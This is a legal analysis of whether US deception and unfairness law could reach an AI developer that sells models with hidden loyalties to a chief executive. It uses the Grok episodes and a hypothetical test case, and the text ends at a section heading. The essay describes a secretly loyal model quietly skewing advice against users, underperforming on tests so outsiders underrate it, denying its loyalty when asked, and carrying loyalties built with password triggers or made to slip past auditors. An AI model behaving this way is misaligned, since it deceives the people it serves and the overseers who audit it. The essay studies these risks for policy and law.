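# Whether US laws against deception could reach an AI developer that sold models with hidden loyalties

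## What is a hidden model loyalty, and why turn to deception law?

A hidden loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately built into an AI model, to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. The models in question are mostly large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT or Grok. Their behaviour comes from training, in which the developer adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model produces the desired outputs. A customer cannot find a loyalty by reading those settings, the way a programmer can find an instruction by reading code. A firm could therefore use the model for years to draft contracts or check software without learning that it would skew the work in someone else's favour when an opportunity arose.

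No US statute forbids hidden loyalties by name, but several broad and fairly old laws prohibit deceiving people to get their money. The Federal Trade Commission Act, the securities laws and the False Claims Act look relevant to a developer that sold a model with a hidden loyalty. How far they would reach is an open question, because no court appears to have decided a case of this kind.

### What counts as a hidden loyalty

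Researchers usually call a hidden loyalty a "secret loyalty" and the favoured party the "principal", meaning the beneficiary. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests when nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. Operators are firms that build products on someone else's model. The paper's online summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds the important condition that someone must have intentionally caused the model to behave this way.

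The beneficiary might be a state, a corporation or an executive at an AI company. The loyalty can be narrow or broad, both in when it activates and in what the model then does. It may activate only on a set trigger, such as a password, or the model may look for chances to help the beneficiary in every conversation. Once the loyalty is active, the model may do one fixed thing, such as inserting a particular flaw into software, or it may choose whatever it judges would help most.

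Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), compare a model with a hidden loyalty to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. They worry about secretly loyal systems inside governments and armies, a much graver problem than a consumer complaint. But they think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI developer, who has the access needed to give a model a secret loyalty. That executive's company also sells the model.

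*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay about AI systems that might hide their real goals, lists some forms of loyalty that are milder than espionage. A model might work harder for the beneficiary than for anyone else, or drop its usual restrictions for him. It might also just overrate him and trust his word more than the evidence warrants.

### What does not count

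Many models favour somebody without having a hidden loyalty. An airline's chatbot may follow a rule to recommend the airline's own flights, for example, and its users should expect this. Some developers publish a model spec, a document that sets out how their model should behave. Kwon and colleagues call such loyalties overt, and think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with them.

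A messier example dates from February 2025. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an odd instruction in its system prompt, the standing text that a developer places ahead of each conversation. It told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and said that Musk had no part in it and that the company had reversed it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Somebody wrote the instruction on purpose, and it shielded two named men, but users caught it because xAI lets them review its prompts. If someone had trained the same instruction into Grok, where no user could read it, it would have come very close to a hidden loyalty.

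Ordinary bias is a lean that a model picks up from its training data or general design choices, usually not at the request of anyone who benefits. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, a peer-reviewed audit of four leading models, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek favours China but also rates some Western leaders highly. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports a Washington Post analysis in which ChatGPT frequently presented left-leaning arguments while Google's Gemini overwhelmingly gave both sides. A customer might reasonably object to any of these leans, but none of them is service to a particular actor.

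Deliberate slant is harder to classify. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. They concluded that xAI had repeatedly adjusted the public version towards conservative talking points, sometimes in direct response to Musk's complaints. If that is right, xAI slanted Grok intentionally, and partly because Musk was displeased. But the definition of a hidden loyalty depends on whose interests the model serves, and promoting Musk's opinions is not quite the same as serving his interests. Someone could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

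Errors are easier to distinguish from hidden loyalties. In July 2025, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. xAI later explained that the model had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme that called it "MechaHitler". The error benefited no one, including xAI.

Training can also leave a model with goals its developer never wanted, a problem researchers call misalignment. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes a goal's origin from its content. An extremist who poisons training data to insert an ideology has planted a goal on purpose, but that goal isn't a loyalty. If a model develops a drive for self-preservation, nobody planted that goal and it doesn't serve any person or group. A badly designed training signal could also make a model loyal to its developer's chief executive without anyone intending it. According to the essay, this accidental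 loyalty is fairly plausible, because a model may learn who made it, and the human writing in its training data includes many characters who are loyal to their creators.

The researchers' definition excludes accidental loyalties, but a developer could still be liable for selling a model that has one. If the developer discovered the loyalty and kept selling the model without telling buyers, it would know as much as a developer that had planted one deliberately, and a law against deceiving buyers could apply to it in much the same way.

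### The nearest real case: Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within days, as The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported, users noticed that it would sometimes look up Musk's stance on an issue before giving an opinion. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, bought a subscription and reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. The model's visible reasoning showed it searching the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, noting that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and then answering "Israel".

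The behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements, then answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok gave a long reply with a table of arguments on each side. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes Grok searching for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not when someone asked about the best type of mango.

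Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this. The system prompt did not mention Musk, and it told the model to find sources representing all parties to a controversy. Willison guessed that Grok "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and that its reasoning led from there to Musk's opinions. On 15 July xAI gave much the same account. It said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis.

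xAI is of course an interested party, and the clean prompt does not settle the matter, since a loyalty trained into the model would not appear there. The better evidence for an accident is how openly Grok did it. Any user could expand the reasoning and watch the searches happen, which is a strange way to run a secret. Grok 4 shows roughly what favouring one man might look like in a product on sale, and on the available evidence it probably wasn't a hidden loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the case in about that spirit, as an illustration that holds "whether deliberate or not".

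Musk had presented Grok 4 as a maximally truth-seeking AI, and xAI conceded in a comment in the prompt that relying on its developers' public statements was not the policy it wanted for such a system. The contrast between that marketing and the searches would be more useful to a lawyer arguing deception than the searches alone.

### Why the loyalty alone may break no specific law

A model may be disposed to favour its developer's chief executive but not yet have had occasion to do so. At that point it has stolen nothing and damaged no one's computer. The federal computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who (among other things) knowingly transmit code and so intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Other statutes punish the theft of trade secrets. If the model one day planted a flaw in a customer's software or copied out the customer's formulas,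 prosecutors would have a familiar kind of crime to pursue, but until then they have only the model's disposition. A charge of attempt or conspiracy might come earlier if the executive had a particular crime in mind, but wanting the model to favour the executive when it matters is not a plan for any particular crime.

Much of what a loyal model did might also be legal in itself. For example, it could write a gentler summary of the chief executive's record or rank a rival's product second, as people do for their employers every day.

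The sale, by contrast, has already happened. Buyers paid, and the developer probably told them something about what they were getting. If it misled them, the wrong may be complete on the day of purchase, well before the model acts on its loyalty. This is why lawyers focus on what the developer told buyers rather than on the loyalty itself. The wrong lies in concealing the loyalty, so it would be hard to show that a developer had deceived anyone if it had clearly disclosed the loyalty to every buyer.

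Deterrence is another reason to try deception law. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that whoever plants a loyalty has money, a career and freedom to lose, so the prospect of a penalty can deter them, whereas it can't deter a training process that goes wrong by accident. The essay expresses less confidence that discovering a loyalty would be incriminating enough by itself to lead to a serious penalty for anyone.

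### The test case

A hypothetical developer sells the same model to consumers by monthly subscription, to firms that use it in their own work, and to federal agencies under contract. It also sells shares to investors. It has trained the model to favour the company's chief executive when the stakes are high.

The model debugs code and plans holidays as well as any competitor's. But it gives some users biased help without their knowledge. A reporter investigating the chief executive gets worse help than she would on another subject, a firm negotiating against a company he owns gets slightly bad advice, and an agency comparing bids gets a comparison that favors him.

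This loyalty is broad in both respects, since the model has to judge for itself when the stakes are high and what would help. The test case therefore assumes somewhat more than has been shown publicly. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that researchers have built narrow loyalties, some of which got past auditors, but leaves open whether anyone can build broad ones with current methods. In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to slip a loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed, but expected this to get much easier as AI took over the work of building AI. The legal questions would be much the same for a cruder loyalty triggered by a password.

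The developer also keeps a stronger model for its own use and tells no one outside the company about it, which is concealed internal deployment. Forethought noted that companies commonly run models in-house for months before release, and that nothing at the time required them to publish what those models could do. State transparency statutes have since begun to address that gap. A hidden loyalty could also help conceal a model's capabilities, because a beneficiary could instruct a loyal model to underperform on tests so that outsiders would underrate it.

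What the developer says about the model it sells comes in three versions:

- Version A: it expressly denies any hidden loyalty. Its website, its contracts and its statements to investors all declare that the model has no secret allegiance to anyone, the company's executives included.
- Version B: it says only that the model works for the user.
- Version C: it says nothing relevant. It advertises the price, the speed and the number of languages, and never touches on whose interests the model serves.

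### Five legal ideas and three laws

A used car is enough to explain the legal terms. Suppose that the car was in a crash in April, which bent its frame.

A *misstatement* is a false statement, as when the seller tells the buyer that the car has never been in an accident when it has. Version A is the equivalent.

A *half-truth* is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The seller truthfully says that the car passed its inspection in March, and says nothing more. Version B mostly belongs here, because the model does work for the user nearly all of the time. But a buyer's lawyer might call "works for the user" simply false, and the developer's lawyer might call it advertising too vague for anyone to rely on.

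A *pure omission* is silence that does not make anything the speaker has said misleading. In Version C, the seller posts only a photograph and a price. This is generally the hardest of the three versions to challenge, since American law does not usually require a seller to volunteer everything he knows.

*Materiality* requires that the false or missing fact matter to the other side's decision. A car buyer would care about a bent frame but not a replaced floor mat. Each law has its own test, but there is at least some reason to think buyers care about a model's allegiances. During the Grok episode, Willison (2025) told the Associated Press that people buying software "don't want surprises" such as a model checking what Musk thinks.

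*Scienter* is the guilty state of mind that a fraud law requires, such as knowledge or recklessness. A seller who has the repair bill in his drawer has scienter, but one who repeats in good faith what the previous owner told him does not. Scienter looks simple to establish in the test case because the developer inserted the loyalty itself. It might be harder to establish in practice. Forethought describes a hypothetical chief executive who has AI systems do all the work of inserting the loyalty, with no other human aware of it. The staff who wrote "works for the user" would then have believed it was true.

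Each of the three laws protects a different group. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices and chiefly protects consumers, although the Federal Trade Commission has also used it on behalf of small firms. The securities laws, above all the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, protect people who buy and sell shares, who may never have used the model. The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 against suppliers who were cheating the Union army, protects the government by penalising anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. The stronger model in the developer's own data centre has no buyer, so a case about it would probably have to rest on what the developer told investors, customers or officials about the company.

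## Does selling a model with a hidden loyalty deceive its buyers under the FTC Act?

Congress largely left the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the courts to decide what counts as deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC's main test is in its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception. Under that test, a developer that expressly denied any hidden loyalty (Version A of the test case) would very probably be found to have deceived buyers. One that said only that its model works for the user (Version B) might well be too, but the FTC would need evidence of what buyers took those words to mean. A developer that kept quiet (Version C) would have the best defence. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a reading of the test that would also cover developers that kept quiet. Digital-rights groups and a former FTC official are among those who have objected.

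### The 1983 test

A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, and if the false or missing information is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that any customer was actually deceived, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in its comments to the agency.

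An express claim is one the seller states outright, such as "this model has no secret allegiance to anyone". An implied claim is one that reasonable buyers would infer from the seller's words. The FTC can sometimes identify an implied claim from the advertisement itself, by considering the whole document and how its phrases fit together. In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed this where the implied claim is reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement.

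When a claim is less clear, the FTC needs outside evidence of how buyers understood it. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, lists surveys, consumer testimony and copy tests, in which people view an advertisement and report what they think it promised. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, criticizes the 2026 proposal in his comment.

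The FTC generally leaves alone exaggerations that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, which lawyers call puffery, and it rarely pursues statements of opinion. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a submission from a technology think tank, cites a case that the conservative video producer PragerU brought against YouTube under a different false-advertising statute. PragerU said YouTube had betrayed its public commitment to free speech. In 2020 an appeals court rejected the claim because lines such as "everyone deserves to have a voice" were too vague to prove false.

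The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business would not advertise something it thought buyers didn't care about. It presumes the same of implied claims that the seller meant to convey, and of claims about central matters such as health, safety or how well a product works. In an endnote to the 1983 statement, the FTC promises "special caution" with other implied claims.

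The FTC need not show intent to prove deception. It asks how buyers would understand a claim and whether the claim is true, so a seller can deceive buyers with a false claim it sincerely believed. If the chief executive in the test case had arranged the loyalty alone, the good faith of the staff who wrote the website would not prevent a finding of deception under Section 5, though it would matter a great deal under a fraud law that requires scienter. Sayyed agrees with the FTC that a developer also cannot excuse a misleading claim by showing that it acted for reputational or political reasons or to comply with another law.

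### Firms as consumers

The FTC's protection of consumers covers firms as well as individual subscribers, and the developer in the test case sells to both. FTC staff wrote in a post that companies hosting AI models and selling access to them must keep their commitments to customers wherever they make them, including in promotional material, terms of service and online marketplaces. The customers they meant included online stores, hotels and banks.

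Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) observes that many of the FTC's latest AI cases concern claims that one business made to another, and that the same standards apply however sophisticated the buyer is. The law firm Benesch describes one of these cases, a suit against Air AI, which had told entrepreneurs and small businesses that its product could replace human customer-service representatives.

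The buyer's sophistication still affects what counts as misleading. When a seller aims a claim at a particular audience, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that audience would understand it. A bank's procurement lawyer is less likely than a student to treat a slogan as a promise, but more likely to have asked for a written assurance that the model acts only on the bank's instructions. If the seller gave that assurance and it was false, the seller would have made a false express claim.

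### Earlier cases about AI products

The FTC has dealt with many false claims about AI, nearly all of them about performance. In September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One involved DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the service could not substitute for a human lawyer's expertise, though the company claimed it could. The complaint also alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's output matched a human lawyer's, according to Marketing Brew's *FTC announces cases against five companies for allegedly deceptive AI claims* (2024).

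Evolv, which makes security scanners, agreed to a court order in November 2024 after the FTC challenged its claims about detecting weapons. Workado had advertised the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, and the FTC's order against it became final in August 2025. All three companies had made claims about what a product could do, and the FTC could check those claims by testing the product or by asking whether the company had ever tested it.

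A model with a hidden loyalty might still perform as advertised. The model in the test case debugs code as well as its competitors do, so a developer that advertised its coding ability would have told the truth. The performance cases establish that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, as Sayyed and the FTC both accept, but they do little to show deception here unless the developer also made a claim about whose interests the model serves.

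The FTC's privacy cases are a closer match. Its staff post mentions companies that assured people their health or other personal data would stay private and then disclosed it for targeted advertising. The apps may have worked well, but the companies misled people about something that, like a hidden loyalty, was out of their sight and for somebody else's benefit.

The FTC has also favoured simple cases recently. DiResta notes in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the agency set aside its order against Rytr, one of the companies in the 2024 sweep, as part of a retreat from legal theories that might burden AI innovation. The FTC still pursues companies that make deceptive claims about their AI products.

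### The FTC's 2026 proposal on steering

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to issue a policy statement on state laws that require developers to alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. The commissioners approved a draft 2–0 and released it on 1 July 2026. The draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July (91 FR 41638), with comments due by the end of the month.

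The draft is mainly about ideology. In the FTC's press release (2026), Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The FTC's chief worry is that developers will bend factual answers in the name of equity, or to avoid liability under Colorado's AI Act, and it warns them that complying with a state law would be no excuse. But according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC would pursue companies that distort outputs towards undisclosed objectives, including but not limited to ideological ones.

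In a passage that Sayyed quotes, the FTC says that AI companies have told buyers, outright and by implication, that their products try to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC finds this promise partly in marketing and partly in the product's basic appeal, since people buy AI systems to solve problems and get information. Buyers therefore expect the system to pursue the objectives they give it. A developer that deliberately steers it towards something else without telling them has misled them about something that affects their choices. The FTC concludes that such companies "are likely to deceive consumers".

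This comes very close to describing a hidden loyalty. In a passage that Szóka and colleagues quote, the FTC says companies may be tempted to secretly modify their systems to further "their own or their employees' political agendas". A chief executive who had the model protect his political interests would fit that description. Having it protect his business interests would fit the wider theory, because the FTC adds that a company's motive does not matter, whether it is profit, shaping public opinion or something else.

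The evidence in the FTC's draft is thin. To show what developers promise, the FTC quotes marketing lines from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, such as the description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". To show what consumers expect, it relies on a Forbes article about Anthropic research, which found that 8.7% of users checked the facts and claims that mattered in their conversations with Claude. The FTC restates this as consumers accepting outputs without further checking over 90% of the time. Its support for the idea that developers secretly distort facts is a Fox News report about remarks by one Anthropic employee. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) counts only one non-hypothetical example in the draft, and it is an ordinary case about overstated capabilities.

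The FTC exempts hallucinations, which are confident errors caused by the technology's limits. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), it targets steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users. Sayyed thinks this distinction is sensible and wants the FTC to keep and expand it. But the distinction brings something like intent back into a law that normally ignores it, because the FTC would have to show that the developer designed the model to be biased. Grok 4's tendency to look up Elon Musk's opinions would probably fall outside the theory if, as xAI maintained, nobody had planned it. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* points out that models give varying answers to the same question, and that the FTC has no test for telling an honest mistake from a deliberate one.

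A developer can avoid liability by disclosing the loyalty. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces the FTC's condition that the company make clear that it puts other objectives ahead of those consumers requested or would expect. The FTC also wants this notice to be clear, conspicuous and persistent.

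The proposal still appears to be a draft. PYMNTS reported after the comment period closed that the FTC had not finalised it or said when it might, and DiResta's podcast also describes it as a proposal. Even a final version would not be binding, since a policy statement is the weakest instrument the FTC has. Sayyed adds that courts now interpret Section 5 without deferring to the agency because of the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. Meanwhile, the FTC has begun investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

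### Which objections apply to a hidden loyalty?

Most of the critics wrote with political bias in mind. Their arguments work differently when a model secretly favours one man.

Sayyed disputes the implied promise on which the FTC's argument starts. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC has to find an implied claim in what a particular company said, and he thinks it has instead combined several companies' slogans into a single promise for the whole industry. He regards much of that language, such as "like an expert in your pocket", as puffery. Szóka and colleagues note that in 1922 the Encyclopedia Americana promised "scholarly impartiality" and freedom from political or religious prejudice, which was far more explicit than anything AI companies now say. They don't believe the FTC could have enforced that promise.

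This objection is weaker against a developer that has talked about its model's allegiances, because the FTC could rely on the developer's own words instead of attributing a promise to the industry. The objection still applies in full to a developer that has said nothing on the subject.

The next step in the FTC's argument concerns what consumers expect. Sayyed accepts that the 90% figure may show that people rely on AI, but says it doesn't show what they believe about how developers train it. Szóka and colleagues suggest that users who don't check may just be busy or lazy. The FTC concedes that AI systems pursue several objectives at once, often in ways consumers would expect, so Sayyed asks which undisclosed objectives count as deceptive. The FTC doesn't answer clearly, and admits in a footnote that the distinction may be hard to draw.

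Deception would be easier to infer from a hidden loyalty than from ordinary limits on a chatbot's behaviour. Users can reasonably expect a chatbot to avoid insults and refuse to help with crimes. But a firm negotiating a contract is very unlikely to expect its AI system to go easy on the other company because the developer's chief executive owns that company. Buyers probably expect some favouritism, such as a flattering summary of the chief executive's career, and a defence lawyer would emphasise this. The FTC would do better to build its case on the negotiation than on the flattery, and to commission a survey of buyers' expectations either way.

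*Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the consumer-law group NCLC, makes a separate argument about expectations, that removing bias from an AI system deceives no one. This is a serious objection to the FTC's main examples, but it does not help a developer that has added a bias for one person's benefit.

Sayyed says the FTC has presumed materiality when it should prove it. The 1983 statement calls for caution with implied claims that are not presumed material, and he thinks caution is especially necessary where the distortion affects only some outputs. A hidden loyalty could affect very few, and someone who uses the model for recipes may never have a conversation in which it matters. Still, most people would want to know that their accountant secretly answered to somebody else, even if he had only ever done their ordinary tax returns.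 Sayyed accepts that consumers may plausibly care whether a system is answering their question or advancing an undisclosed agenda, and that the FTC might well be able to prove that they do.

He also cites a passage in the 1983 statement about cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate. The FTC examines cases about such products closely before bringing them, because sellers have little to gain from deceiving customers who can easily switch. Szóka and colleagues similarly argue that users can put the same question to several AI services and judge for themselves whether the answers are slanted. This could work for political slant, which shows up when someone asks about politics, but it would not work well for a loyalty that stays dormant in ordinary use. Sayyed recognises this difficulty in his discussion of unfairness, where he says that the existence of rival products is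 not enough if a practice is undisclosed and hard to detect.

Sayyed's complaint about selectivity is perhaps the most damaging to the draft. The FTC's examples of wrongful steering all lean the same way politically, while a footnote exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce legally unprotected content. Yet a user who runs into an undisclosed safety refusal also doesn't get what she asked for. Sayyed would replace the draft's approach with a neutral rule, under which an undisclosed objective is deceptive only if there is evidence that consumers expected otherwise and the difference is material. A hidden loyalty could still be deceptive under his rule, even without the draft.

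"Accuracy" is also hard to measure. Sayyed points out that a question about somebody's marriage has no single best answer against which the FTC could compare a model's response. The digital-rights group EFF (2026), in comments with allied organisations, argues that every model reflects subjective design choices and that there is no "unaltered" version to compare it with. Sayyed would limit the theory to verifiable questions, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint. Whether a developer trained its model to favour a named person is also a verifiable question. The answer may be very hard to prove, but the FTC would not have to decide what perfectly impartial marriage advice looks like.

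### The First Amendment

The constitutional objection is broader. Szóka and colleagues argue that a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech, and that most of this speech is not commercial. The FTC may police commercial speech, which roughly means speech that proposes a sale. In 2004, its chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he saw no way to do so without evaluating the content of the news. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that it is not the government's job to correct the balance of private expression.

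Noble and Tsukayama (2026) make the same point in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, saying that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Sayyed is more cautious and notes that *Moody* did not decide whether a developer's training choices are protected speech.

This objection is partly right. A newspaper may go easy on its owner, and no federal agency can order it to stop. The developer could claim much the same freedom when the model in the test case gives a reporter poor help with a story about the chief executive. A case that required a court to judge whether the model's answers were fair would conflict with *Moody*.

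The FTC could avoid that by challenging the sales claim rather than the model's answers. It took this approach in *Rodale Press* (1967), where it examined the truth of advertisements for a health encyclopedia and did not dispute the book's contents. More recently, a court in *FTC v. Agora Financial* declined to judge the medical theories in a book about diabetes. But it found that the publisher had misrepresented the book by advertising that its method had nothing to do with changing one's diet, when part of the method was entirely about diet. Szóka and colleagues read these as exceptional cases involving public health and claims that were easy to disprove. A denial that the developer trained any loyalty into the model does not concern health, but it is a factual claim about the product, and the FTC could test it against training records without judging the model's political opinions.

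They also concede that when a user asks for advice about products, an AI's answer may be deceptive if it reflects a hidden financial interest. The FTC has long said the same of search engines that don't label paid results. The firm that gets slightly bad advice when it negotiates with the chief executive's other company is in nearly the same position as that user, but the reporter is not.

Szóka and colleagues dispute the FTC's view that motive is irrelevant, since courts consider whether a speaker had an economic motive when they decide whether speech is commercial. But the statement at issue would be an advertisement for a paid subscription, and its purpose would be to sell subscriptions even if the chief executive wanted a loyal model for power and not for money.

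Requiring disclosure raises a different constitutional problem. The government can require sellers to state facts that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and the critics fear that the FTC will force companies to label their own design choices as ideological. Sayyed thinks that a rule limited to accurate, factual disclosure would avoid this problem. The statement "We trained this model to favour our chief executive" would be factual, even if publishing it embarrassed the company.

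EFF also says that the draft exceeds the FTC's authority under Section 5, cannot displace state AI laws, and is vague enough to let officials pressure developers informally ("jawboning"). The dispute over state law would not arise in the test case, because no state requires a model to serve its developer's chief executive. The FTC could also bring a conventional case over a false denial under the 1983 statement without finalising the draft.

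### Applying the test to Versions A, B and C

The denial in Version A is a false express claim, and the FTC would presume that it is material. It mentions the company's own executives, so a buyer would understand that the company is ruling out loyalty to them. That would make it difficult for a defence lawyer to argue that "allegiance" is too human a word to mean anything definite about software.

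The FTC might not have to prove that the loyalty exists. Under its substantiation doctrine, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A developer that denied any hidden loyalty without examining its models, or after only a few casual tests, could be liable on that ground alone. This could matter a great deal if the loyalty were hard to find.

One of TechFreedom's arguments might slightly weaken the presumption of materiality. Szóka and colleagues say the presumption should not apply to statements companies make under government pressure, because it rests on the seller's free decision to advertise. They give the example of a proposed procurement rule that would require AI contractors to supply a neutral, nonpartisan model. If a developer denied hidden loyalties only because the government demanded it, the FTC might need separate proof that buyers cared about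 the denial. The presumption would still apply to a denial the developer chose to publish on its own website.

Whether Version B is deceptive depends on what "works for the user" means. It could mean that the model is useful, which is true and vague enough to pass as puffery. It could also mean that the model acts on the user's behalf, as an agent would, which is false of a model that sometimes acts against the user for someone else's benefit. The surrounding text would probably determine which meaning applies. The second is much more natural if the same page offers help with negotiations and confidential disputes.

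The FTC's staff post describes a helpful precedent. A photo app's developer said that it would not use facial recognition on people's pictures unless they switched the feature on, but left out that this was true only in some places. The FTC treated the omission as seriously as an explicit false statement. A developer that says its model "works for the user", while knowing of an exception for its chief executive, misleads buyers in much the same way. The photo app developer's statement was more definite, however, so the FTC would be wise to run a copy test, showing people the advertisement and asking whom, if anyone, they thought the model might favour over them. The FTC would have a good case if most people said nobody.

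A good survey would also help show materiality, but the FTC might not need one. If the developer chose the phrase to reassure people about whose interests the model served, the FTC could presume that the implied claim was material because the company intended to make it. The FTC would have to prove only that intent, and it might be able to do so with the marketing team's emails, even if nobody on the team knew the claim was false.

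Version C gives only a price, a speed and a list of languages, so there is no wording to interpret. But the 1983 statement also covers omissions. In some circumstances the FTC can presume that silence will leave buyers with a false belief, and in others it needs evidence of what they expected. The statement cites *Leonard Porter* (1976), a case about whether buyers of unmarked goods in Alaska assumed that Alaska Natives had made them by hand. Sayyed takes it as an example of the need for evidence, while Szóka and colleagues think the proof need not be elaborate in an ordinary sale of goods.

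The July draft would help the FTC most here, because it bases the promise partly on the nature of the product. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement On Personalized Pricing* (2026) describes a separate FTC draft that applies similar reasoning to prices. Under that draft, a shop may deceive a customer by not telling her that a price is based on her personal data, if she reasonably believes that everyone is offered the same price. A buyer who assumes that an AI assistant has no secret beneficiary is in a comparable position. But neither draft binds a court, and a judge who was unwilling to find a promise in a list of languages could rely on the traditional reluctance to punish silence. Without persuasive survey evidence, the FTC would be more likely to lose Version C than win it.

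Even if the developer says nothing about the loyalty, subscribers can ask the model whether it favours anyone, and a model with a hidden loyalty would presumably deny it. Szóka and colleagues argue that chatbots' answers should receive constitutional protection because developers speak through them. By the same reasoning, the denial would be the developer's own express claim, made to a paying customer before her next monthly renewal. A court might hesitate to go that far, since every mistake a chatbot makes about itself could then be a false advertisement. It would have less reason to hesitate if the developer had trained the model to deny the loyalty.

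Finally, the developer might state deep in its terms of service that outputs "may reflect the interests of the company and its officers". This would not help it much when the buyers are consumers. The FTC and the courts have long held that fine print does not cure a misleading impression that the seller has created more prominently. Although Sayyed criticizes the July draft, he thinks it follows those cases on disclosure.

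The phrase "may reflect the interests of the company" is also too vague. It has the same defect as telling a customer she has received a "specially selected" price, which the FTC says in its pricing proposal would probably mislead her because it leaves out how the shop selected the price. A large firm whose lawyers reviewed every clause of the contract would have a weaker complaint than a subscriber who clicked "agree", although even the lawyers might not guess what this clause meant. An adequate notice would have to tell users, somewhere they would see it, that the developer trained the model to favour the developer's chief executive, sometimes against their interests. Few people would subscribe after reading that, which is fairly good evidence that the fact is material.

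## Could the sale be unfair even if nothing false was said?

A developer that says nothing about whose interests its model serves (Version C of the test case) has a good defence against a deception charge. But Section 5 also bans unfair practices, and the FTC can prove unfairness without identifying a misleading claim. It must instead prove injury to consumers, which looks feasible if the model exposed customers' data or cost them money, but very difficult if the main harm was political.

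If courts accepted the industry-wide promise in the FTC's 2026 proposal, even the developer in Version C might not count as silent, and the FTC would have less need to argue that the sale was unfair. Sayyed disputes that promise.

### The unfairness test

Congress added the test for unfairness to the FTC Act in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. § 45(n). A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

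Most of this comes from a policy statement that the FTC sent to two senators in 1980. The agency explained that substantial injury usually means lost money, and sometimes a risk to health or safety. Trivial and speculative harms don't qualify, and ordinarily neither does emotional harm. The FTC said it would not ban an advertisement just because it offended some viewers' social beliefs. But it added in a footnote that an injury may be substantial if it does a small harm to many people or raises a significant risk of concrete harm.

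The 1980 statement gave public policy a bigger role than it has today. The FTC thought a legislature or court could sometimes condemn a practice so clearly that the agency need not prove injury separately. Its example was a mail-order firm that sued customers in courts too far away for them to reach easily, a practice the FTC had found unfair by analogy with the constitutional right to due process. Congress had reacted badly to the agency's looser use of unfairness in the 1970s. Under the 1994 text, the FTC may weigh established public policy as evidence, but that policy "may not serve as a primary basis" for finding a practice unfair. Howard Beales, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, also gives public policy only a subsidiary role in a paper on the agency's website about the "rise, fall, and resurrection" of unfairness.

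### When silence is deceptive, and when it has to be unfair

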